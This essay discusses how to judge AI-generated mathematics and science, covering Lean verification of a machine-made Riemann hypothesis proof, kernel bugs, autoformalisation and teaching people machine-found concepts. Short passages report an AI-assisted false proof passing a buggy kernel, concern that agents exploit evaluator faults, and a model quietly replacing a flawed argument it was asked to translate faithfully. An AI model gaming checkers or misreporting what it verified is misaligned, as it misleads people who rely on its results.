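Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to explain why a planet was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted, and the two failed predictions looked alike at first. The first planet was Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, Le Verrier again proposed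 an unknown planet. Astronomers looked for it for decades and found nothing, because the fault was in Newton's law.

A defender of a machine's idea can explain a failed prediction in the same way. If a new material does not conduct electricity as a model predicted, the laboratory may have made it badly. Popper accepted such an explanation only if people could test it too. Le Verrier's explanation for Uranus met this condition because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes. The laboratory could test its explanation by looking for impurities and making a second sample. But a defender who says only that the prediction was too subtle for human experimenters gives them nothing to test.

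### Keeping score

Many useful predictions are approximate, so one miss refutes very little. A forecaster who predicts five days ahead where a hurricane will arrive, and is off by 80 kilometres, has done well. People judge such forecasters by recording many predictions in advance and measuring all the errors in the same way.

The US National Hurricane Center and a Google DeepMind neural network both forecast the paths and strength of hurricanes. Michael Lowry (2026) compared their forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. DeepMind's model predicted the paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and predicted the storms' strength roughly as well. If the official five-day forecasts missed by an average of 300 kilometres, a 30 per cent improvement would reduce that to 210. A person can calculate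 the average miss from lists of the forecast and actual positions, without knowing any meteorology or anything about the network.

A model with a good average can still be wrong about the next storm. A record covering part of a season includes a limited number of storms, and few may resemble the one approaching. But if the model's forecast for that storm differs from the official one, its record is a reason not to dismiss the forecast merely because an experienced forecaster finds it odd.

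Protein design is easier to score in one respect, because a laboratory can test each design separately. Many drugs have to bind, or stick, to a target molecule. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports evidence of binding for designs against five targets. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026) gives the overall success rate as 11 per cent. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, so that rate is for the GPT-6 and biology models combined.

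A source that is wrong 89 per cent of the time can still be useful to a laboratory that can test many of its designs. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests twenty has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds, because 0.89 to the power of twenty is about 0.1. If it could test only one, its chance would be 11 per cent. The researchers do not need to know why a design should work before they test it, but they do need to know that their test detects binding. This is one of Duhem's extra assumptions, and they can check it by testing proteins that they already know bind or do not bind.

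### How much a rejection is worth

Often nobody can find a counterexample, a faulty step or a failed prediction, and the judges have only the impression that an idea looks wrong. How seriously to take that impression depends on how often the source of the idea is right. Suppose that judges reject half of the puzzling ideas that are right and 95 per cent of those that are wrong. They examine 1,000 puzzling ideas from each of two sources. Ten of the first source's ideas are right, and 500 of the second's.

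| | First source | Second source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right ideas | 10 | 500 |
| Right ideas rejected | 5 | 250 |
| Wrong ideas rejected | 940.5 | 475 |
| Share of rejected ideas that are right | 0.5% | 34% |
| Share of accepted ideas that are right | 9% | 91% |

The judges are equally skilful in both columns. They are almost certainly correct when they reject an idea from the first source, but about a third of the ideas they reject from the second are right. Their approval is also much stronger evidence that an idea is right when it came from the second source.

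In general, if p is the proportion of a source's ideas that are right, r the proportion of right ideas that the judges reject and w the proportion of wrong ideas that they reject, the share of rejected ideas that are right is

rp / (rp + w(1 − p)).

A rejection multiplies the odds that an idea is right by r/w, where r is the share of right ideas the judges reject and w is the share of wrong ideas they reject. For these judges, r/w is 0.5/0.95, or a little over half, so even odds become roughly one to two. An impression that an idea is wrong is therefore quite weak evidence. It seems decisive with the first source mainly because nearly all of that source's ideas were wrong to begin with.

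A specific objection can be much stronger evidence that an idea is wrong. Suppose the judges reject an idea only if they can point to a fault and a second person confirms it. They might then reject 60 per cent of the wrong ideas and only 2 per cent of the right ones. From the second source they would reject 300 wrong ideas and 10 right ones, so only about 3 per cent of the rejected ideas would be right. But they would fail to reject 200 wrong ideas instead of 25, so they would have to treat any idea they did not reject as undecided instead of accepting it.

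Real records are rarely as clear as the invented ones. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI's model attempted. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five of the attempts were probably correct and accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong. Five out of ten looks like the second source in the table, but with so few problems, a model that could solve only a quarter of such problems would still get five or more right about one time in thirteen.

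The record's value as a guide also depends on which ideas it covers. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release and published results on 372. A reader should be much more willing to believe that a strange-looking step is a mistake in an attempt picked at random from all 4,000 than in a published manuscript. Even the published manuscripts may mislead if most of them are easy to follow, because a model can be reliable on those and still be wrong in most of the cases that puzzle its readers. The formula should use the proportion for puzzling ideas, which people can learn only by following up some of the ideas they were inclined to reject.

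## What a computer-checked proof establishes when nobody can read it

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof, so the proof can settle whether an answer is right, which its source's track record can't do. The machine-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed this check in November 2026, when nobody could yet explain how it worked.

### How Lean checks a proof

Someone who uses Lean writes a statement and then a proof of it, both in the same language. Here is a complete example:

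```
theorem twice_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exists n
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and states that for every whole number n there is a k such that n + n = 2k. The second line sets k to n. The third line proves the remaining claim, n + n = 2n, by calling omega, Lean's built-in procedure for simple arithmetic. If the second line set k to n + 1 instead, omega would have to prove that n + n = 2(n + 1), which is false, and Lean would report an error.

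Nobody has to trust omega, because when it succeeds it produces a longer proof in elementary steps, which Lean passes to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of logical rules. If omega or an AI system makes a mistake, the kernel should therefore reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, a statement that the kernel accepts follows from the axioms, however the proof was found.

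Long proofs in Lean rarely start from the axioms. They build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), puts its length at 2.5 million lines in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

Before AI systems could write long proofs, a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about it. It needed only minor corrections. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team checked and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze could have explained the idea to anyone who asked.

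In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that the run took eleven days and that people wrote none of the Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the proof was 13 million lines long and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians already understood the argument in this case too.

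### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the frequency of prime numbers matches what is expected. There are 78,498 primes below a million, 130 fewer than the standard estimate of 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for any x of at least 2,657 is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), which is about 550 for a million. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before, but that under the hypothesis the overall distribution of primes stays close to the expected pattern.

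Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code on 20 November. Maier reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain them. The last five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of it for related functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the archive is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

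Alpöge wrote in a footnote that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the number, and a few days later he apologised and called it a joke. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. In Taiwan, 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports instead that the 250,000 pages existed but were much too wordy to serve as a proof. Since Alpöge published neither version, the Lean code is a better measure of how much a reader would have to get through.

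Reading 17 million lines at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours, or about 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. Dense code could take more than ten seconds a line.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Reading it at the same speed would take 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks, instead of 24 years. They also posted a version of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by volunteers to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorems did not use, which removed only about 8 per cent and left code that never compiled. Sernau's group had to rewrite the arguments to get much further.

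The first release was therefore in grade two, too long for a person to read through, mostly because of how Claude had written it. Even the short version may remain in grade three for a while, since a reader can confirm each of its 76,000 lines and still not know why they lead to the hypothesis.

### What is known of the method

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on an easier version of the problem, about curves in finite number systems. He counted points by turning them into the zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial whose highest power is x^d has at most d zeros, and a repeated zero uses up more than one of them. For example, (x − 1)²(x + 1) has a highest power of x³ and is zero twice at 1 and once at −1. If someone can build a polynomial that is zero at least m times at each of N points, then mN is at most d, so

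N ≤ d/m.

The more often the polynomial is zero at each point, the tighter the limit on the number of points.

This does not carry over directly to the primes, because ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. The chain grows with the square root of the length of the sum over primes that the proof must control.

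Knowing an outline like this falls well short of understanding the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein offers a 265-page draft guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes. The draft reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions but proves none of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those.

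From what people have read of it so far, the proof seems to combine existing fields instead of creating a new one. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares it with four other formal proofs by sorting their steps into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, effectively twelve, and had the highest share of links between steps that crossed from one field to another, at 29 per cent. The figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and a program sorted the steps by the names of files and results. But they fit a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reported by Torres, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

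Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the original code. Most of the rest builds tools for it, including many well-established theories that were not yet in Mathlib, so much of the length comes from mathematics that people already understand. The chain of theta lifts may well be new, but specialists know what a theta lift is, and nothing found so far suggests that the proof depends on a concept people cannot form.

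### Four checks in a day

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), a guide to claims of this kind. He lists four questions that people should answer before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis.

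Buzzard asks first whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, thanks to a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had examined it before there was any proof to fit it to. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. In ordinary notation, the statement is:

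if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians have long known about the Riemann zeta function's zeros at the negative even numbers. The function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis excludes that point.

Next, somebody has to compile the code by running Lean on all the files to build the complete proof. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. Jay reports that the original Riemann code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

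Code can compile and still prove something other than what its title suggests. For example, an author could redefine the zeta function as one with no zeros. The proof would then be trivial, but its last line would still read "Riemann hypothesis". To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's own statement. Two programs then compared it with the theorem Alpöge's code proves, and both found an exact match.

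Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a fault in the kernel. The communities ran several checkers, some written in other languages by independent programmers, on an exported copy of the proof that contained no code that could interfere with them. Rubinstein also ran his own checks. One of the independent checkers, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five results depend on and found no errors. The results use only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

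Maier notes that some of the slowest runs were unfinished on 22 November and that Buzzard was waiting for one of them. Four days later, the shortened proof passed a similar run, in which six kernels accepted it after five hours.

### When the checker is wrong

The fourth question matters in practice. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, although it was invalid.

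de Moura (2026) explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types of object from old ones. With certain nested definitions, the kernel discarded part of the information before it had checked it, and a badly formed expression could hide there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction. From a contradiction anything follows, so the same trick would have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis, or its opposite. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

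The false Collatz disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the disproof passed both checkers, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. If three checkers each had an independent one in a hundred chance of accepting a particular false proof, all three would accept it only one time in a million. But that calculation is unsafe when a person or program has searched for a proof that passes all of them.

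In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean programmer Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that some people feared AI agents would quietly exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an agent do this without being told to. Still, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the strictest checks for them. This seems sensible, because searches have often exploited faults in their evaluators.

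Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own reliability. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one as long as set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians are willing to assume.

Con-leche could still fail in some ways. The program that turns its code into machine instructions might contain a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Lean's official kernel also had to check the proof of con-leche's reliability, which makes the reasoning slightly circular. And Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, so an AI system from the same family produced both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. That would be more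 worrying if con-leche were the only checker. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, a fault in it would have to get past several checkers written by different people in different languages, and past the proof that such a fault is impossible.

### Somebody still has to read the statement

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Buzzard gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are whole numbers and n is at least 3. The claim is false because the whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement without an error, although no one could prove it.

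A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the misstated theorem may then have a valid proof. For example, Lean's subtraction of whole numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. One can therefore easily prove in Lean that some whole number n equals n − 1, because n = 0 satisfies the equation. A reader who didn't know the convention might think the proof contradicted ordinary arithmetic.

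The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Buzzard gives a harder case, the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists these groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. A person could read them in under sixteen hours at ten seconds a line, but would need to know the subject very well to notice a wrong definition. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because if the list left out a group, the statement would be false and would have no proof.

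People can also test a statement by deriving something familiar from it. Maier reports that volunteers combined the Riemann proof with an earlier formal result to obtain Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the numbers that divide n is less than

e^γ × n × ln ln n,

where γ is about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. For 5,040 they add up to 19,344, slightly more than the limit of 19,237, which is why the inequality starts after that number. Mathematicians had already shown that Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's statement had been trivial by accident, nobody could have derived such a precise fact from it.

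Other results have had less scrutiny. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it proved the main theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar result from a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, which used Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

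### A correct theorem with a different argument

Most readers of a machine's proof will want an argument in ordinary language. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates such an argument into a formal language, seems to offer a way to check it. In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that this process often checks something other than the original argument.

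An AI system given a theorem and an argument for it can be asked either to produce any formal proof of the theorem or to translate the argument faithfully, including any mistakes. Only the second task tests the argument, but the first is much easier to score because the proof checker Lean can confirm success automatically.

They illustrate the difference with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

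which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and since a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative in this range, the theorem follows. They asked the model to write their argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. A person who looked only at Lean's verdict would have concluded that the bad proof was sound.

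The same thing can happen in research. For decades, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, as a written paper and Lean code, that it can when a suitable outside force pushes the fluid. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ.

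One difference concerns a function F on a two-dimensional surface and an operation N, which measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction. The proof has to undo N and show that the result, N⁻¹F, is under control. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its first r derivatives reaches. For each m, the paper and the code give these limits, where C and K do not depend on F:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

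Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The paper thus needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in the result, and the code needs five. These numbers come from how each adds up the waves that make up F. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Undoing N can multiply this by 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about (1 + |k|)^m, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. With the code's fifth derivative, the bound becomes 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, and the sum converges faster.

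The written step therefore looks right. F also has derivatives of every order, so requiring a fifth does not affect the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatch is no reason to doubt the result. But anyone reusing the four-derivative estimate has to check it by hand, because the code proves a weaker one. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's by a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

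They also prove that no program can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. This rules out a method that works for every text, but leaves open how well people and AI systems can translate a particular paper. Volunteers found 293 false statements in Alessandro Masullo's draft, which shows that translators can expose mistakes if they keep close to the text. As Torres points out, the Riemann proof avoids the difficulty because it had no written argument to mistranslate. Any explanation that people write for it now will need its own check.

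### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had quarrelled earlier over a proof they could not read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that an even smaller map would also need five colours, which is impossible because they had started with the smallest. The calculations took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could check them all by hand.

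The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what "proof" meant. Until then, he thought, a proof had been something a mathematician could survey, going through it from beginning to end and seeing that it was right. Now mathematicians were relying on evidence that a machine had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematical genius called Simon, who at first gives ordinary proofs but later just announces results. The other Martian mathematicians come to trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification.

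Paul Teller replied that people survey a proof to check whether it is one, so a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. He seems right about checking. People can also miss mistakes in a proof they can read. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. But Tymoczko was right that something had been lost when nobody could survey the proof, since a person who surveys a proof may also learn why the theorem is true.

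In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean. Doubters no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem, only a small kernel that many other proofs had also tested. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reached that stage within a day, so it was more thoroughly checked after one day than the four-colour theorem had been after twenty-eight years. But it was much less well understood, because Alpöge's first release left nearly everything to the computer, whereas Appel and Haken had explained their strategy in print and left only the cases to the computer.

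Simon is a good comparison for an AI system whose answers people accept because its earlier answers were right, but not for Claude's Riemann proof. The kernels' check of that proof would be just as reliable if Claude had been wrong about every other theorem it had attempted.

### Using a theorem nobody can explain

People can use a certified theorem without waiting for an explanation. Maier writes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and where the proof covers what they assume, those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. One example is Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers. If the generalised hypothesis holds for the functions in Alpöge's theorems, a number n is prime if it passes a short calculation for every whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)². A hundred-digit number needs about 106,000 of these calculations, which a computer can do quickly.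 Programmers can now rely on the test without understanding theta lifts.

A certificate is less useful to someone who wants to extend the result. The name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often covers wider families of functions than Alpöge's theorems do. To know whether the method would work for those wider families, a mathematician has to know which steps depend on special features of the functions Alpöge treated. The kernels check only that each step is valid, so their output doesn't identify those steps. Maier reported in November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, will consider an award only after a solution has been published for two years and is generally accepted by mathematicians. Mathematicians disagree about how far an unexplained proof counts as a solution.

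A formal proof also needs a formal statement to prove. OpenAI's theorem shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds, but water consists of molecules, and the equations only approximate its behaviour. An engineer could use Lean to check that a bridge will stand, given certain loads and a certain strength of steel. If the machine that designed the bridge had used too low a wind load, every kernel would still accept the proof.

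## Whether people can be taught what the machine found

Programs checked the Riemann proof in about a day, but explaining it is taking much longer. Explaining a result, simplifying it and fitting it into what people already know is called digestion. If people can usually digest what machines find, many ideas that now look beyond human understanding just haven't been explained yet.

### From a proof to a textbook

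In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave that July, the mathematician Terence Tao describes five stages a solution must go through. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody writes an explanation that other mathematicians can follow. The community accepts the result once referees have read it and other researchers have begun to use it. Finally, it becomes part of the standard theory, where textbook authors state it in its natural generality and replace the first proof with the right one. Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable.

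AI has sped up the first two stages most. Programs can check whether a formal proof is valid, but they can't judge nearly as reliably whether an explanation is good. Tao finds that AI systems write almost flawless sentences but often dwell on trivial steps and rush the new ones. He also thinks an explanation can be too smooth. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, so the reader knows where to slow down. As a frustrated young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. Human authors can also describe their false starts, whereas AI systems reveal little about how they reached a result.

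The later stages also depend on volunteers, who get little credit for reading other people's proofs. By the summer of 2026, a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert offering to vouch for them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Tao expects such backlogs to grow at every stage and calls the result "proof indigestion".

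On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released three results, two of them with colleagues, all with Lean proofs. The same day, Tao (2026) listed them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* from the most digested to the least. The first was a proof, written up by the team for human readers, that a fluid without friction can develop infinite speeds with no outside force. The second was the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Readers of that paper could see the general strategy, which was to build an approximate flow by computer that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. But the proof still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only as Lean code. All three had passed the same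 check in Lean, so the order reflects how well people understood them, not how certain they were.

### Three days in July

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has got much further. Alpöge announced it on Sunday 19 July 2026, and others had verified it by the next morning in London, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July.

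The checking was quick because the whole counterexample fits on three lines. It is a function F that turns three complex numbers x, y and z into three others:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

F sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The result alone doesn't show which point it came from, so F cannot be undone everywhere. The remaining check is that the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much F stretches a small region around each point, is never zero. It is −2 everywhere, so F can be undone near every point. The conjecture said that no such function exists.

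Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out how unlikely such a counterexample looks. For polynomials of this size, the determinant could have 1,330 terms, and all except the constant have to cancel, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust between them. On the Tuesday after the announcement, Tao posted an explanation for readers with little algebraic geometry, building on an earlier, more geometric one.

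His explanation starts from multiplying polynomials. Take a linear expression L = as + bt, multiply it by a quadratic expression Q in the same two variables, and the product is a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic usually cannot tell which L and Q it came from. For example,

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

and any of the three factors could have been L, with the other two making up Q. So multiplication cannot be undone everywhere. But a person who already knows roughly what L was can tell which factor it must be, as long as L does not share a factor with Q. Multiplication can therefore be undone near each such pair, and it has both of the properties that a counterexample needs.

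The three points above are the three ways of factorising this cubic. Their first coordinates, 0, 1 and −1, are the coefficients of s when L is t, s − t/2 and −s − t/2. (The minus signs in the last one do no harm, because Q changes sign as well.)

Multiplication starts with five numbers, two in L and three in Q, whereas F starts with three. Tao removes the extra two with two conditions. One ensures that L and Q share no factor and also fixes their scale, since 2L and Q/2 would otherwise give the same product. The other sets the coefficient of s²t in the cubic to 1. Tao then proves by calculation that three ordinary coordinates can label all the pairs that meet both conditions, with polynomials converting one description into the other. He found that there are essentially three possible kinds of second condition and that only one works, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation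 of why.

The explanation removes most of the coincidence. Since multiplication can be undone near every allowed pair, the determinant is never zero, and a polynomial in complex variables that is never zero must be constant. The 1,329 other terms therefore had to cancel. A reader can now explain why there are three points and see that a different second condition would have failed. The counterexample was in grade three on the Sunday, known to be correct but unexplained, and had mostly reached grade one by the Tuesday. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so a machine also helped people understand the result.

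This was a favourable case, because the counterexample was short and famous enough for experts to set aside other work and study it. Two weeks later, Tao (2026) examined another AI-assisted result in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. The HRT conjecture was that a finite number of copies of a signal that fades away, each shifted in time and pitch, can never be combined so that they cancel exactly. Four mathematicians found twelve copies that do cancel. Tao noticed that all but one of the twelve shifts lie on a regular grid, and an earlier theorem rules out cancellation when all of them do. The counterexample is therefore only just outside the cases already settled. Its discoverers had made this easier to see by writing the final argument by hand, with an overview and a discussion of earlier work.

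### Explaining the Riemann proof

Nobody has digested the Riemann proof nearly this thoroughly, but people have begun to map its structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into fourteen components and reduces it to three steps.

The first step sets a ceiling on how far certain weighted sums over the primes can rise above their expected value. The ceiling is x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. It holds throughout ranges from some Y to Y^(3/2), such as from a million to a billion, and there are such ranges however far out one looks. In the second step, a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would push these sums above the ceiling, so there are no zeros there. The third step uses the function's symmetry. Any zero to the left of the line, apart from the known ones at negative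 even numbers, would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The guide's makers also checked them separately in Lean, assuming the ceiling. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses the long chains of theta lifts and several other advanced theories. Michael Rubinstein expanded his guide from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day, adding a fully worked version of the simplest case and a list of the published results that the Lean code uses. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said that week, according to McBurnett.

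Many people want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest, but sees an advantage in having a human author to ask. That advantage may be limited, since Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. He expects the argument to become much simpler, and intends to try to understand it and explain it to others.

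### What players learned from machines

How much people have learned from a machine is hard to measure in mathematics but easier to measure in games, where researchers can count good moves. The chess experiment by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2025, is the most direct test so far of whether people can learn a concept that has no name.

The researchers first had to find such concepts inside AlphaZero. In a given position, the program calculates several lines of play and prefers one of them. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the preferred line and along a clearly worse one. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

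v · aₜ ≥ v · bₜ

at every step t, where aₜ and bₜ are the activations in the better and the worse line. In other words, v gives the better line at least as high a score at every step. Many lists of weights can do this, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

They then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they compared AlphaZero's activations in its own games with its activations in human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from human games. To test teachability, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions in which the concept was strongly present and which that version did not yet play well. They kept the concept only if this student then did better on new positions of the same kind than a student trained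 on other positions. The teachability test eliminated most of the candidates.

In the final stage, four grandmasters each solved positions based on several concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last round than in the first, although some improved much more than others.

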